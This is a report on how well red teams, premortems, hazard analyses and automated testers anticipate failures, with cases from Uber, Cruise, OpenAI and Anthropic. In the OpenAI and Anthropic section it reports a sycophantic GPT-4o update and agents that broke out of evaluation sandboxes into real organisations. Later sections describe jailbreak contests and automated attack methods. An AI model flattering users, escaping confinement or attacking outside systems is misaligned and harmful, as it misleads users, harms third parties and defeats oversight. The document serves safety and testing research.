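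Past experience can limit what people expect, too. Slovic and colleagues quote Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing land on flood plains treated the floods they remembered as an upper limit on future losses. People also commonly overlook the possibility that a single event could disable several supposedly independent protections. A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

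### What the premortem experiments measured

A premortem, in which a team explains an imagined failure, might help people think beyond the list in front of them, but the evidence for it is often overstated. In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so some of the extra ones may have been wrong. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Gary Klein misreported this result in a 2007 article, where he wrote that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

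In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins measured confidence instead. They had 178 students each use one of five procedures to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. By Collins' account, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident, which can't be checked because the plan was hypothetical. The recovery is just as hard to interpret, because students may have regained confidence from solutions that wouldn't work.

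A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff addressed the question more directly. They randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, which was to fit a torpedo with a fuse that triggers near a target instead of on contact. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew of serious problems that the original planners had missed. Academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Collins reports that the premortem teams found more risks that were both plausible and creative, and were better at identifying the problems that had surprised the original planners.

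This is the best evidence because the teams' ideas could be compared with what actually went wrong. But it is only one experiment, with between 17 and 25 teams. An engineer who knew the history of torpedoes could also have remembered the answer instead of imagining it, although random assignment should have spread such engineers across both methods.

In studies of real projects, premortems have produced plenty of ideas. EFCOG, an association of contractors who run US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held at the Savannah River Site over nearly eight years and strongly endorsed the technique. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in all, designing video games. On average, each team thought of 17.8 distinct reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons concerned designs that were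 too complicated. The teams had written down a remedy, but surprisingly few simplified their designs.

### Hazard analyses and later accidents

The process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, have examined their designs for hazards since well before modern AI, and they can compare the results with actual accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish plants and added 18 from a data bank. They broke each event into its contributing factors and judged which of these an analyst would have identified with each of four methods, including the guide-word method HAZOP.

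Overall, they judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors. The share was 66% for physical factors such as equipment, 49% for human factors, and 33% for factors involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the plant's state were the hardest to identify. The methods often covered management problems only in general terms. For example, an analysis may include poor communication as a risk without specifying which message will fail to arrive.

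These percentages probably overstate real foresight. Suokas and Pyy knew what had happened when they judged what an analyst would have found, so hindsight may have made some factors look easier to identify than they were. They also assumed an analysis of the whole plant, which many companies would not pay for.

In an earlier study, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had separate analysts examine the same installation and also compared their findings with actual accidents. The analyses produced much useful information but missed some factors behind the accidents. Suokas attributed this partly to the search procedure, which he thought was more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm. A group using HAZOP gets its questions from the guide words but still has to think of the answers.

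*Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models* (Taylor, 2025) compares risk analyses of 105 process plants with the accidents that later happened there. Taylor led the analysis workshops over 36 years, using HAZOP and other methods. The plants had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. The analyses had predicted half of these accidents, but poor safety management meant nobody prevented them. The other half involved rare types of hazard that the analysts hadn't known about.

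Taylor's record is more informative than a hypothetical judgement, but he was assessing predictions from workshops he led himself. His results also depend on how specific a prediction had to be to count as correct, since almost any analysis of a refinery will include fire.

The figure of one-half is also presumably too low, because the 82 accidents don't include any that the analysts predicted and managers prevented. If managers prevented half of the accidents the analysts foresaw, there would have been 41 more accidents without the analyses, and the analysts would have foreseen 82 of 123, or two-thirds. The true figure is unknown because nobody can observe the accidents that didn't happen.

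Practitioners disagree about whether the method or its users are at fault. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy with a commercial interest in hazard analysis, says that 70–80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation, so a study has to cover such periods. It also says that inaccurate procedures, poor diagrams and missing expertise make oversights more likely. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, thinks the tools are out of date. She argues that HAZOP and fault trees rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because computers, human roles and the scale of production have changed. Suokas and Pyy's low figure for management and information is consistent with her argument, though it dates from 1988. Leveson developed STPA, the main alternative, and a fair comparison would require applying STPA and the older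 methods to the same plants before anyone knew what would go wrong.

### Uber and Cruise

An AI developer can overlook a situation because nobody imagined it, nobody tested it, or nobody acted on the test result. Published accounts of accidents often give enough detail to tell which happened.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The street lights were on and the road was dry, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In a passage quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, the agency found that the vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software changed its classification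 of her several times. Because she was not at a crosswalk, it did not predict that she would cross, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports.

City drivers often see pedestrians cross away from a crosswalk. Whether or not an engineer at Uber raised the matter, the company could have discovered the failure by having someone push a bicycle, or a dummy on wheels, across a closed road. Uber was also able to fix the problem. After the crash, it told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

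Uber was relying on a human operator to catch what the software missed, but the operator was looking at her phone. Less than five months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. A red team could easily have predicted a jaywalker and a distracted operator, but it's not clear who at Uber would have been responsible for acting on the prediction.

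The Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was much less ordinary. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too. The engineering firm Exponent found that it then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over while she was underneath (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The car dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

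Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the first impact. Afterwards, it lost track of where she was and misidentified both its own position and the part of its body that had hit her, according to Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024). Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, according to the company's description, quoted by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

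Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions because it clears the road for others. Cruise appears not to have considered the case in which someone is under the car, so this looks more like a failure of imagination than the crash in Tempe does. Red teams can often find a failure mode without guessing the events that will first trigger it. A tester would have had little chance of imagining this exact sequence, with its hit-and-run driver, but only needed to ask what happens if the car misunderstands a collision and moves anyway. A rule to stay put when in doubt would protect someone under the car however they got there.

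Cruise's organisational failure came after the collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that this was partly because it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. It hired a law firm to review its conduct and Exponent to examine the technology. Koopman (2024) notes that much of the law firm's 109-page report deals with who knew what and who told whom. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Better disclosure would have given regulators the facts they needed to decide whether the other cars could stay on the road, though it would not have prevented the woman's injuries.

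### OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could reinforce a user's doubts or anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

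Before the release, the model had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release were specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because trial users seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

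The people in this case did much of what advocates of human red teams say they can do. They knew of the risk, and some sensed a problem that the automated evaluations had missed. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to a vague complaint, as many companies would have done. User approval was also a poor guide to this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. One would still need to know how often testers say that a model feels off when nothing serious is wrong, because the warning carried little information if they say it about every model.

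In 2026, developers learned that their own tests could harm outsiders. OpenAI's incident report and an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR describe how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In both cases, people had assumed that the test was isolated from the outside world. They already knew that an AI system might get out of confinement, but they had checked the isolation less thoroughly than the models. By September, when OpenAI reported that another agent had got past its restrictions during training, developers knew from experience that such failures could happen.

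### Better ideas or better follow-up

Limited evidence supports some remedies for a lack of imagination. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people pay more attention to a cause once someone has written it down, so a longer list should help. It would also make sense for a second group to write its own list before seeing the first, because a group that starts with someone else's tree tends to accept its omissions. Relevant experience seems to help too, judging by the mechanics' results and the smaller bias that *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found among people who knew the subject. Gallop and Bischoff's experiment supports the premortem, but nobody seems to have repeated it with an AI system.

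To address unfamiliar hazards, Taylor proposes comparing each design with a large database of past accidents, which a language-processing program helps to prepare and search. This makes sense for the half of the accidents in his study that involved hazards unknown to the analysts. It would help less with AI systems, because they have a much shorter history of accidents and companies have not always disclosed what happened.

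Taylor's figures also give a rough idea of how much could be gained from more imagination and how much from acting on existing warnings. Let $a$ be the share of foreseen accidents that managers prevent. If the analysts had foreseen the other 41 accidents as well, managers would have prevented about

$$41a$$

of them. If the analysts had foreseen nothing more but managers had successfully acted on every warning, they would have prevented the 41 that were already in the reports. Since managers didn't prevent every foreseen accident, $a$ is less than one and better follow-up would have prevented more. If $a$ is one-half, perfect foresight prevents about 20 accidents and perfect follow-up prevents 41.

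The calculation assumes that managers would have treated the additional warnings no better than the ones they received. It also leaves out the cost of acting on every warning, including the many about hazards that never cause an accident. A long list from a red team can make this problem worse, because the one important item may be among hundreds that the company has no time to examine.

There is less research on how to get organisations to act on findings. Requiring someone to record a decision on each finding, with reasons, would at least show whether a company had considered it. Giving a safety team the authority to delay a release would go further, and might have helped at Uber, though Uber had no separate safety division to hold that authority. Neither measure has experimental support like the premortem's, and the game designers' experience suggests that people may leave a plan unchanged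 even when their own team warns them.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the measurements looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy directly and to let some users try models earlier. The rule on blocking releases addresses what went wrong in April 2025, but its value depends on how staff apply it when the next complaint is equally vague and a delay would be expensive.

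## Do people and machines find different failures?

Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some testers sensed a problem that the automated evaluations missed. A developer with a limited testing budget needs to know how often this happens, and how often programs find what people miss.

Suppose a program finds ten failure modes for $1,000 and a red team finds ten for $100,000. If the two lists are the same, the developer should have used only the program. If they share six, the team's other four cost $25,000 each, which may be worth it if one of them would have killed a pedestrian. The size of the overlap would also give some idea of how many failures both missed. The developer couldn't work out any of this from the two totals, yet researchers who compare people with programs often report only totals or success rates.

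### Manual and automated attacks on the same targets

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a public website where people try to break language models, for instance by getting one to reveal a secret. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges.

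All the authors work for Dreadnode, the AI-security company that runs Crucible, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. A bigger problem is that users chose their own method. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about language models than someone who only types a few messages. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones, so persistence alone might explain much of the difference.

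The researchers also had to infer who had used a program. Their initial rules classed sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions with over 1,000 as automated, which put most people who gave up quickly in the manual group. They used two language models to judge less obvious cases. One identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881.

Limited evidence suggests that the two methods succeed on different problems. On one challenge, nine of 33 users succeeded, all using automation. On another, seven of 83 succeeded, all by hand, but only about two people had tried automation there. Mulla and colleagues conclude that programs are better at systematic search and people at creative reasoning. But on one challenge that they classify as systematic search, successful users were faster by hand (3.9 minutes) than with automation (25.8 minutes).

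The study recommends combining human ideas with automated execution, but users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who only automated. Perhaps the mixed group had harder problems because people added a second method after the first had failed, so the data can't show whether combining the two helps.

Even a fair contest on Crucible wouldn't show whether either method discovers failure modes that nobody has described, because the organisers had set every goal in advance, as at DEF CON.

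### Success rates and variety

A tester that succeeds more often doesn't necessarily find more kinds of failure. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same computer system. One model succeeded fully in 85% of its runs. Another succeeded in 56%, but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The first model is the better choice for confirming a known weakness, while the second might be better for finding many ways in, though some of its paths may exploit the same weakness.

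*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compares attack methods devised by people with methods devised by a program. Against one version of Llama, the human methods succeeded in 75% of cases and the program's in 78%. The paper gives two figures for their combined success rate, 82% and 86%. If the two sets had failed independently, both would have failed in $0.25\times0.22$, or 5.5%, of cases, and the combined rate would have been about 94%. The lower actual rate suggests that the two sets mostly worked on the same cases, although the program may not have tried every method on every case.

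Human testing is also hard to separate from automated testing, because people write the instructions for automated tests. The simulations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* began with five sets of instructions from real human exercises. The researchers made 45 versions by adapting each set to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave every version to the same attacking program and ran 22,500 attacks on five models.

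Very general and very specific instructions produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse. These are again success rates, not kinds of failure. But every version of the instructions named the harm to look for, so a person had largely decided what the program could find before it started. A comparison of the kinds of failure found by a red team and a program may therefore partly compare two sets of human instructions.

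### A program proposes and a person chooses

People often know what to test but write too few variations. In a two-hour experiment described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), 18 people with experience of language software looked for bugs in a model. Some tested the right concepts but found no more bugs than others because their test cases were too alike.

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, used a language model to vary the tests. Their tool, AdaTest, starts with a topic and a few tests, each made up of an input and a statement of what the system should or shouldn't do with it. For example, software that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative shouldn't label "I am a racial minority" as negative.

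AdaTest shows about seven existing tests to a language model, originally GPT-3, which writes 25 to 150 similar ones. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the system under test and puts the failures and near failures at the top of a list. A person reads the first few, rejects any whose expected answer is wrong, keeps the good ones and may group some under a new topic. The tests the person kept then guide the language model's next suggestions.

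One user began with "This is not good", which the system correctly rated as having no chance of being positive. Several rounds later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the system rated as positive with 94% confidence. A person could easily write that sentence, but would have to try many harmless-looking variations to find it.

In a trial with ten experts, AdaTest users found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList, an earlier tool that fills in templates. Another 24 people without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that a content filter marked as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as without it. They always worked unaided first, so practice may explain part of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for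 a factor of 2.5 at most.

In one test of AdaTest, a bilingual speaker looked for English sentences that a commercial system translated into Portuguese with the wrong gender. Working alone, the speaker found four bugs, using combinations of 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about family members and professions. With AdaTest, the speaker found 32 bugs, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates of much greater variety. The test involved only one person, and the researchers had chosen the type of bug beforehand.

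Two development teams used AdaTest, which combines human and machine testing, and found failures they hadn't planned to test for. Several outside red teams had already reviewed the first team's model, but a short session with AdaTest revealed new gender bias. The second team spent an hour testing a model that identifies tasks in emails and found bugs in topics it hadn't thought of testing. Earlier human testing had therefore missed failures that AdaTest could find, but nobody compared the full lists of failures, so it is unclear what AdaTest missed.

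*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaTest++, which gives users more control than the original tool. They can ask for a kind of test in plain words and see all the topics on a map. Six practitioners each spent half an hour testing either a sentiment classifier or a question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures a minute, a rate similar to that with the original tool. The language model generated 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot.

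The six testers drew their first ideas mostly from their own lives. One had a children's maths textbook nearby and asked the bot simple sums. Another asked the sort of travel question they often put to a search engine. The six created 27 topics, of which only two overlapped, though some of this variety arose because they worked on two different systems. If testers differ this much, a comparison between people and a program depends heavily on which people take part.

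Gao, Ilharco and colleagues applied the method to pictures in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022). With their tool, AdaVision, a user names a group such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks some of the tested system's answers as right or wrong, and AdaVision looks for more pictures like the failures. A language model also suggests new groups.

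Forty users found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version without its suggestions or adaptive search. Twelve of them found at least two bugs with the full tool, but only one did with the reduced version. A bug here is a group of pictures on which the system fails unusually often, so it resembles a failure mode more than a single wrong answer does.

Gao and colleagues also compared their human-steered method directly with Domino, a program that groups a classifier's errors and describes each group without human help. They collected new pictures matching each description and ran a strong image classifier on them. It failed on 28.5% of the pictures for the human-steered groups and on 7% to 9% for Domino's. A third of the descriptions from one version of Domino, and more than 60% from another, were nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", or concerned the wrong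 object.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Domino was limited to a standard test set and one of the researchers steered AdaVision for two of the six kinds of object. Still, it's good evidence that a person can turn a set of errors into an idea that predicts more errors, which Domino seldom did.

### Working through a dark junction

The same loop could test a driverless car. For example, a tester might name the topic "junction with dead traffic lights" and write four tests where the car should stop and take its turn. A language model would write 100 variations, and a simulator would run them. A program would then rank them by how close the car comes to a collision and how long it blocks the junction, and the tester would examine the worst ten.

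In three of the ten tests, another driver runs into the stationary car. The car could not have prevented this, so the tester rejects them. In four, someone is directing traffic by hand, but the car follows its four-way-stop rule instead. The tester groups these under a new topic, "a person overrides the signals", and asks for more. The generator adds tests with a firefighter holding a torch, a roadworker, and a child pretending to be a police officer. The test with the child is useful because it requires the tester to decide whom the car should obey.

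In the last three, the car stops until a remote assistant answers. The simulator always answers within five seconds, so each delay looks minor. But the tester knows that a power cut affects more than one junction, and adds another topic, "many cars ask for help at once". A simulator with only one car can't test this. Once an engineer has added a fleet and a limited number of assistants, the generator can vary the number of each and the length of the blackout to find when the queue of requests starts to grow.

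A real tester in 2024, without the benefit of hindsight, might have dismissed the three short delays and spent the afternoon on the child.

AdaVision provides some evidence relevant to driving. Its users found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered in snow. They tested it on still pictures from the web, so the results don't show what a car would have done.

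### Whether suggestions narrow the search

A person who relies on a machine's suggestions may stop thinking of failures it hasn't suggested. The fault-tree experiments give some reason to expect this, since people shown an incomplete list of causes largely overlooked the missing ones. A program that favours near failures may make the problem worse by suggesting more of whatever has just worked.

AdaTest++ users showed a similar tendency. The three who tested the sentiment classifier were given a list of 13 topics from earlier research. Each picked a topic from the list and worked from there instead of exploring freely, and they created an average of 3.3 new topics or subtopics. The three who tested the question-answering bot had no list and created an average of 5.6. The difference is weak evidence because only three people did each task, and because the list came from researchers rather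 than the language model.

Other results suggest that a machine's ideas can widen a search. The two AdaTest++ users who created the most topics relied heavily on the language model. The bilingual tester's sentences also became more varied with AdaTest. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 industry practitioners described imaginary users, and a language model used those users' backgrounds and motives to rewrite tests. The practitioners tried directions they wouldn't have thought of themselves and found the suggestions stimulating even when they didn't follow them closely.

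None of these experiments measured how many ideas people missed because they saw the machine's suggestions. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to see suggestions first and others to write their own list first. The non-experts in the AdaTest experiment always started unaided, so the suggestions could not have suppressed their first ideas.

A machine can also help people fool themselves. One AdaTest++ user suspected the sentiment classifier of bias against Mormons and asked for sentences that showed it. The user had no unbiased sentences about Mormons for comparison, and so couldn't tell whether the classifier was reacting to the religion or to the hostile wording. Two other users thought the bot was bad at arithmetic and ignored the sums it got right. Rastogi and colleagues regard this confirmation bias as a significant difficulty. A fast generator probably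 makes it worse, because it can produce as many supporting examples as the user requests.

### Errors of automated judges

When a program runs thousands of tests, another program usually has to mark the answers, and it can raise false alarms. In one AdaTest example, the tool counted a negative label for "I'm tired of being silenced" as a failure. The sentence is negative, and the user rejected the test. False alarms waste time, but missed harms are worse because nobody may ever look at them.

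A judge may also share the weaknesses of the program that writes the tests. In the automated part of their research, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the attacks and judge the answers, and GPT-4o was also one of the six models under test. If it rates a harmful answer as acceptable, the success rate will omit that harm, and the search will move away from it because the program learns from what the judge counts as success.

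More tests can't correct such an error. Suppose a chatbot has two failure modes, each of which appears in 1% of its replies, and the judge flags 80% of the first and none of the second. After 10,000 tests it will have flagged about 80 replies of the first kind and none of the second, and after a million it would still have flagged none of the second. But a person who reads 300 randomly chosen replies that the judge passed has about a 95% chance of seeing the second kind at least once, though they still have to recognise it as a failure.

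People can also misjudge what other groups would find appropriate. AdaTest's non-experts wrote some political statements from their own point of view and others on behalf of the opposing side. Additional raters then judged whether people on the relevant side would consider the statements appropriate to post. The raters approved statements twice as often when testers wrote for their own side. There were only six raters, but the result supports recruiting testers from the groups that a system affects instead of asking others to imagine their views.

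Sometimes a result can't be judged a pass or a failure because nobody has decided what the system should do. AdaTest++ lets users mark such results as "not sure", and they did so when the classifier labelled "She is a single mother who is working to support her children" as positive. A judge that can only answer pass or fail would have hidden the fact that the developer first has to decide what the correct label is.

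### Dividing the work

The evidence is strongest for having machines produce variations within a category that a person has named. AdaTest helped people find more failures in text, and AdaVision did the same for pictures. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated investigators on 56 language models with planted behaviours and report a similar result in *AuditBench*. The investigators' most effective tools used other language models to write diverse prompts. Microsoft's red team works in much the same way, writing software to produce many variations on its testers' ideas.

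Machines are also well suited to repeating tests after a system changes, provided that they adapt the tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg took tests they had developed against Microsoft's sentiment classifier and ran them on Google's. Tests on most topics found failures immediately. Those on immigration found none until the language model suggested one new round of tests, so a developer who only reran the old ones would have missed the problem. Repairs can also cause new failures. When the researchers retrained a model to stop labelling neutral sentences about immigration as negative, it began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Another round of testing exposed this error, though a person still had to decide which labels were correct.

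The evidence best supports using people to decide whether a result is a real failure and what a group of failures has in common. Domino's nonsensical descriptions show what can go wrong without human judgment. The evidence for leaving the search for new categories to people is weaker. AdaTest++ users supplied many categories themselves, but surprising suggestions from the language model often led them to others. The tools' inventors ran most of the trials, which were short and seldom recorded which failure modes only people or only machines had found.

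The AdaTest and AdaVision trials also used GPT-3. Current language models can draw on far more information and investigate for much longer, so they can probably suggest many categories of failure that once required a person to think of them. A developer could check this on its own product by comparing the possible kinds of failure that its red team and a language model list independently.

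## Can the coverage of such an exercise be measured?

If a red team and a language model list possible failures independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Developers could use this estimate to decide whether to keep searching.

A developer needs to measure coverage of situations separately from coverage of real failure modes, and also needs to know whether the failures found in testing are the ones that happen in use. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that decides how the car moves. Their program ran 20,635 simulated tests, exercised 63% of the decisions in the planning code and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours. They sorted these into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 root causes. The 63% measures how much of the code they tested, but it is not known how many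 root causes remain undiscovered or which of the 15 would cause trouble on a real street.

### Coverage of a described space

The simplest way to describe a space of situations is a checklist. Engineers list the conditions in which an automated vehicle should work, such as road types, weather and light, and call them its *operational design domain*. A team can then count how many of these it has tested. But Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers and knew of no method for defining such a domain completely. Engineers may therefore disagree about whether a failure is a fault in the car or the result of using it outside its domain.

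A checklist also leaves out combinations. Suppose it has ten conditions with three values each, such as clear, rain and snow for the weather. Three tests can include every value once, but there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations. *Combinatorial coverage* counts only small groups of values, such as pairs. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with nine possible pairs of values, for a total of 405. Each test includes 45 of these, so covering all 405 takes at least nine tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that the practical number may be two or three times the minimum, which would still be fewer than 30 tests.

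Testing only small groups of values makes sense if few conditions have to coincide to trigger a failure. Richard Kuhn and others at the US standards agency NIST collected evidence on this. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 were described in enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of values would have revealed 97% of those flaws, and the most complicated one needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the limit of six holds for all or nearly all of thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all combinations of four to six values as "effectively exhaustive", but says this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

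This is good evidence about conventional software, although the 233 recalls without enough detail may have included the more complicated failures. It is much weaker evidence about learned systems. The closest example to a learned system in Kuhn and colleagues' paper is an expert system that planned operations for a NASA spacecraft. Pair testing found over 80% of two kinds of bug in its planning software, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. A driving system may also react to details that nobody would put on a list of conditions, as the lane-keeping software in the WOGAN tests did.

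A failure can also occur when a single condition takes a value that nobody listed. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because it reached a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4 ever had, which caused an error when the software converted a number. A test at that velocity would have exposed the error without any unusual combination of conditions.

Coverage can be high even when the tests leave out a whole condition. Suppose a robotaxi company covers all 405 pairs with tests of a single car, and somebody then adds an eleventh condition, the number of cars in the area, with the values one, a hundred and a thousand. There are now 495 pairs, and the old tests cover 435 of them. The company would have reported 100% coverage before the condition was added and would still report 88% afterward, although it has never tested more than one car.

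### Coverage inside a network

A single picture may run nearly every line of a neural network's code, so the share of lines executed reveals little about how thoroughly testers have examined the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage* as a replacement. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and a set of tests covers it if at least one test raises its output above a threshold $t$:

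$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\text{number of neurons with output above } t \text{ on at least one test}}{\text{total number of neurons}}.$$

The share of neurons a test covers depends on the output threshold above which a neuron counts as active. In an example with six neurons, four have outputs above 0 but only one has an output above 0.75, so the same test covers 67% of the network at the lower threshold and 17% at the higher one. At a threshold of 0.75, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. Advocates of this measure could reasonably argue that nobody had tested the inactive neurons.

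But tests with higher neuron coverage don't seem to find more failures. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard attack methods by adding a term that encouraged more neurons to become active. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks that classified pictures or steered cars, then compared neuron coverage with test quality. Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 results, higher coverage went with less natural pictures.

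Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of testing, though they don't call it useless. A "defect" in their experiment was a successful attack that changed pixels slightly, so the results don't show how neuron coverage relates to failures in new contexts. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the tests behind the earlier, more favourable results found faults because they came from an adversarial search, not because they covered more neurons.

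Later measures have other problems. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 measure of how widely neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce the variance to 62.5, so the score falls even though the team has tested more. The measure's inventors suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10% in the 2026 paper's experiments. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell how close coverage is to complete.

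Testers can instead measure coverage of a generator's latent space. Dola and colleagues published a method in 2023 that uses a variational autoencoder to turn each test picture into a short list of latent numbers. The tester then counts the combinations of latent values that the tests include. Six latent numbers, each divided into five ranges, would give 375 pairs of ranges to cover. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, this kind of coverage correlates strongly with finding faults, more strongly than critics have found for neuron coverage.

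The autoencoder learns the list of conditions from pictures, so nobody has to write it by hand. But because those pictures are historical data, a test set could reach 100% coverage without including anything missing from them.

The level of detail in a description also affects its coverage. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimated how much of a system's use falls into states that its data contain fewer than five times. Their simplest description of recordings from wearable motion sensors had 14 states, one for each activity, such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 states, adding the intensity of movement gave 78, and the poorly covered share grew each time. With a still finer description, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples. They got a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, though so few admissions would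 leave most diagnoses poorly covered anyway.

A company can raise its reported coverage by describing the world in less detail, without running another test. Coverage percentages are useful for comparing two exercises only if both exercises used the same description.

### Estimating how many failure modes remain

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, returning them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of faults in a program from the overlap between the faults that independent inspectors find.

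Suppose a human team finds 40 failure modes and a generator finds 60, with 12 in common. The team found 12 of the generator's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all failure modes, its 40 findings imply a total of 200. In symbols,

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 60}{12}=200,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each search found and $m$ is the number in common. Together the searches found $40+60-12=88$ modes, so an estimated 112 remain.

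Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. Even if the real total is 200 and every assumption holds, the overlap will usually be between 7 and 17, which gives estimates between 343 and 141. The estimate also depends on how reviewers match the two lists. If a reviewer decides that four more pairs of findings describe the same failure mode, the overlap rises to 16 and the estimate falls to 150.

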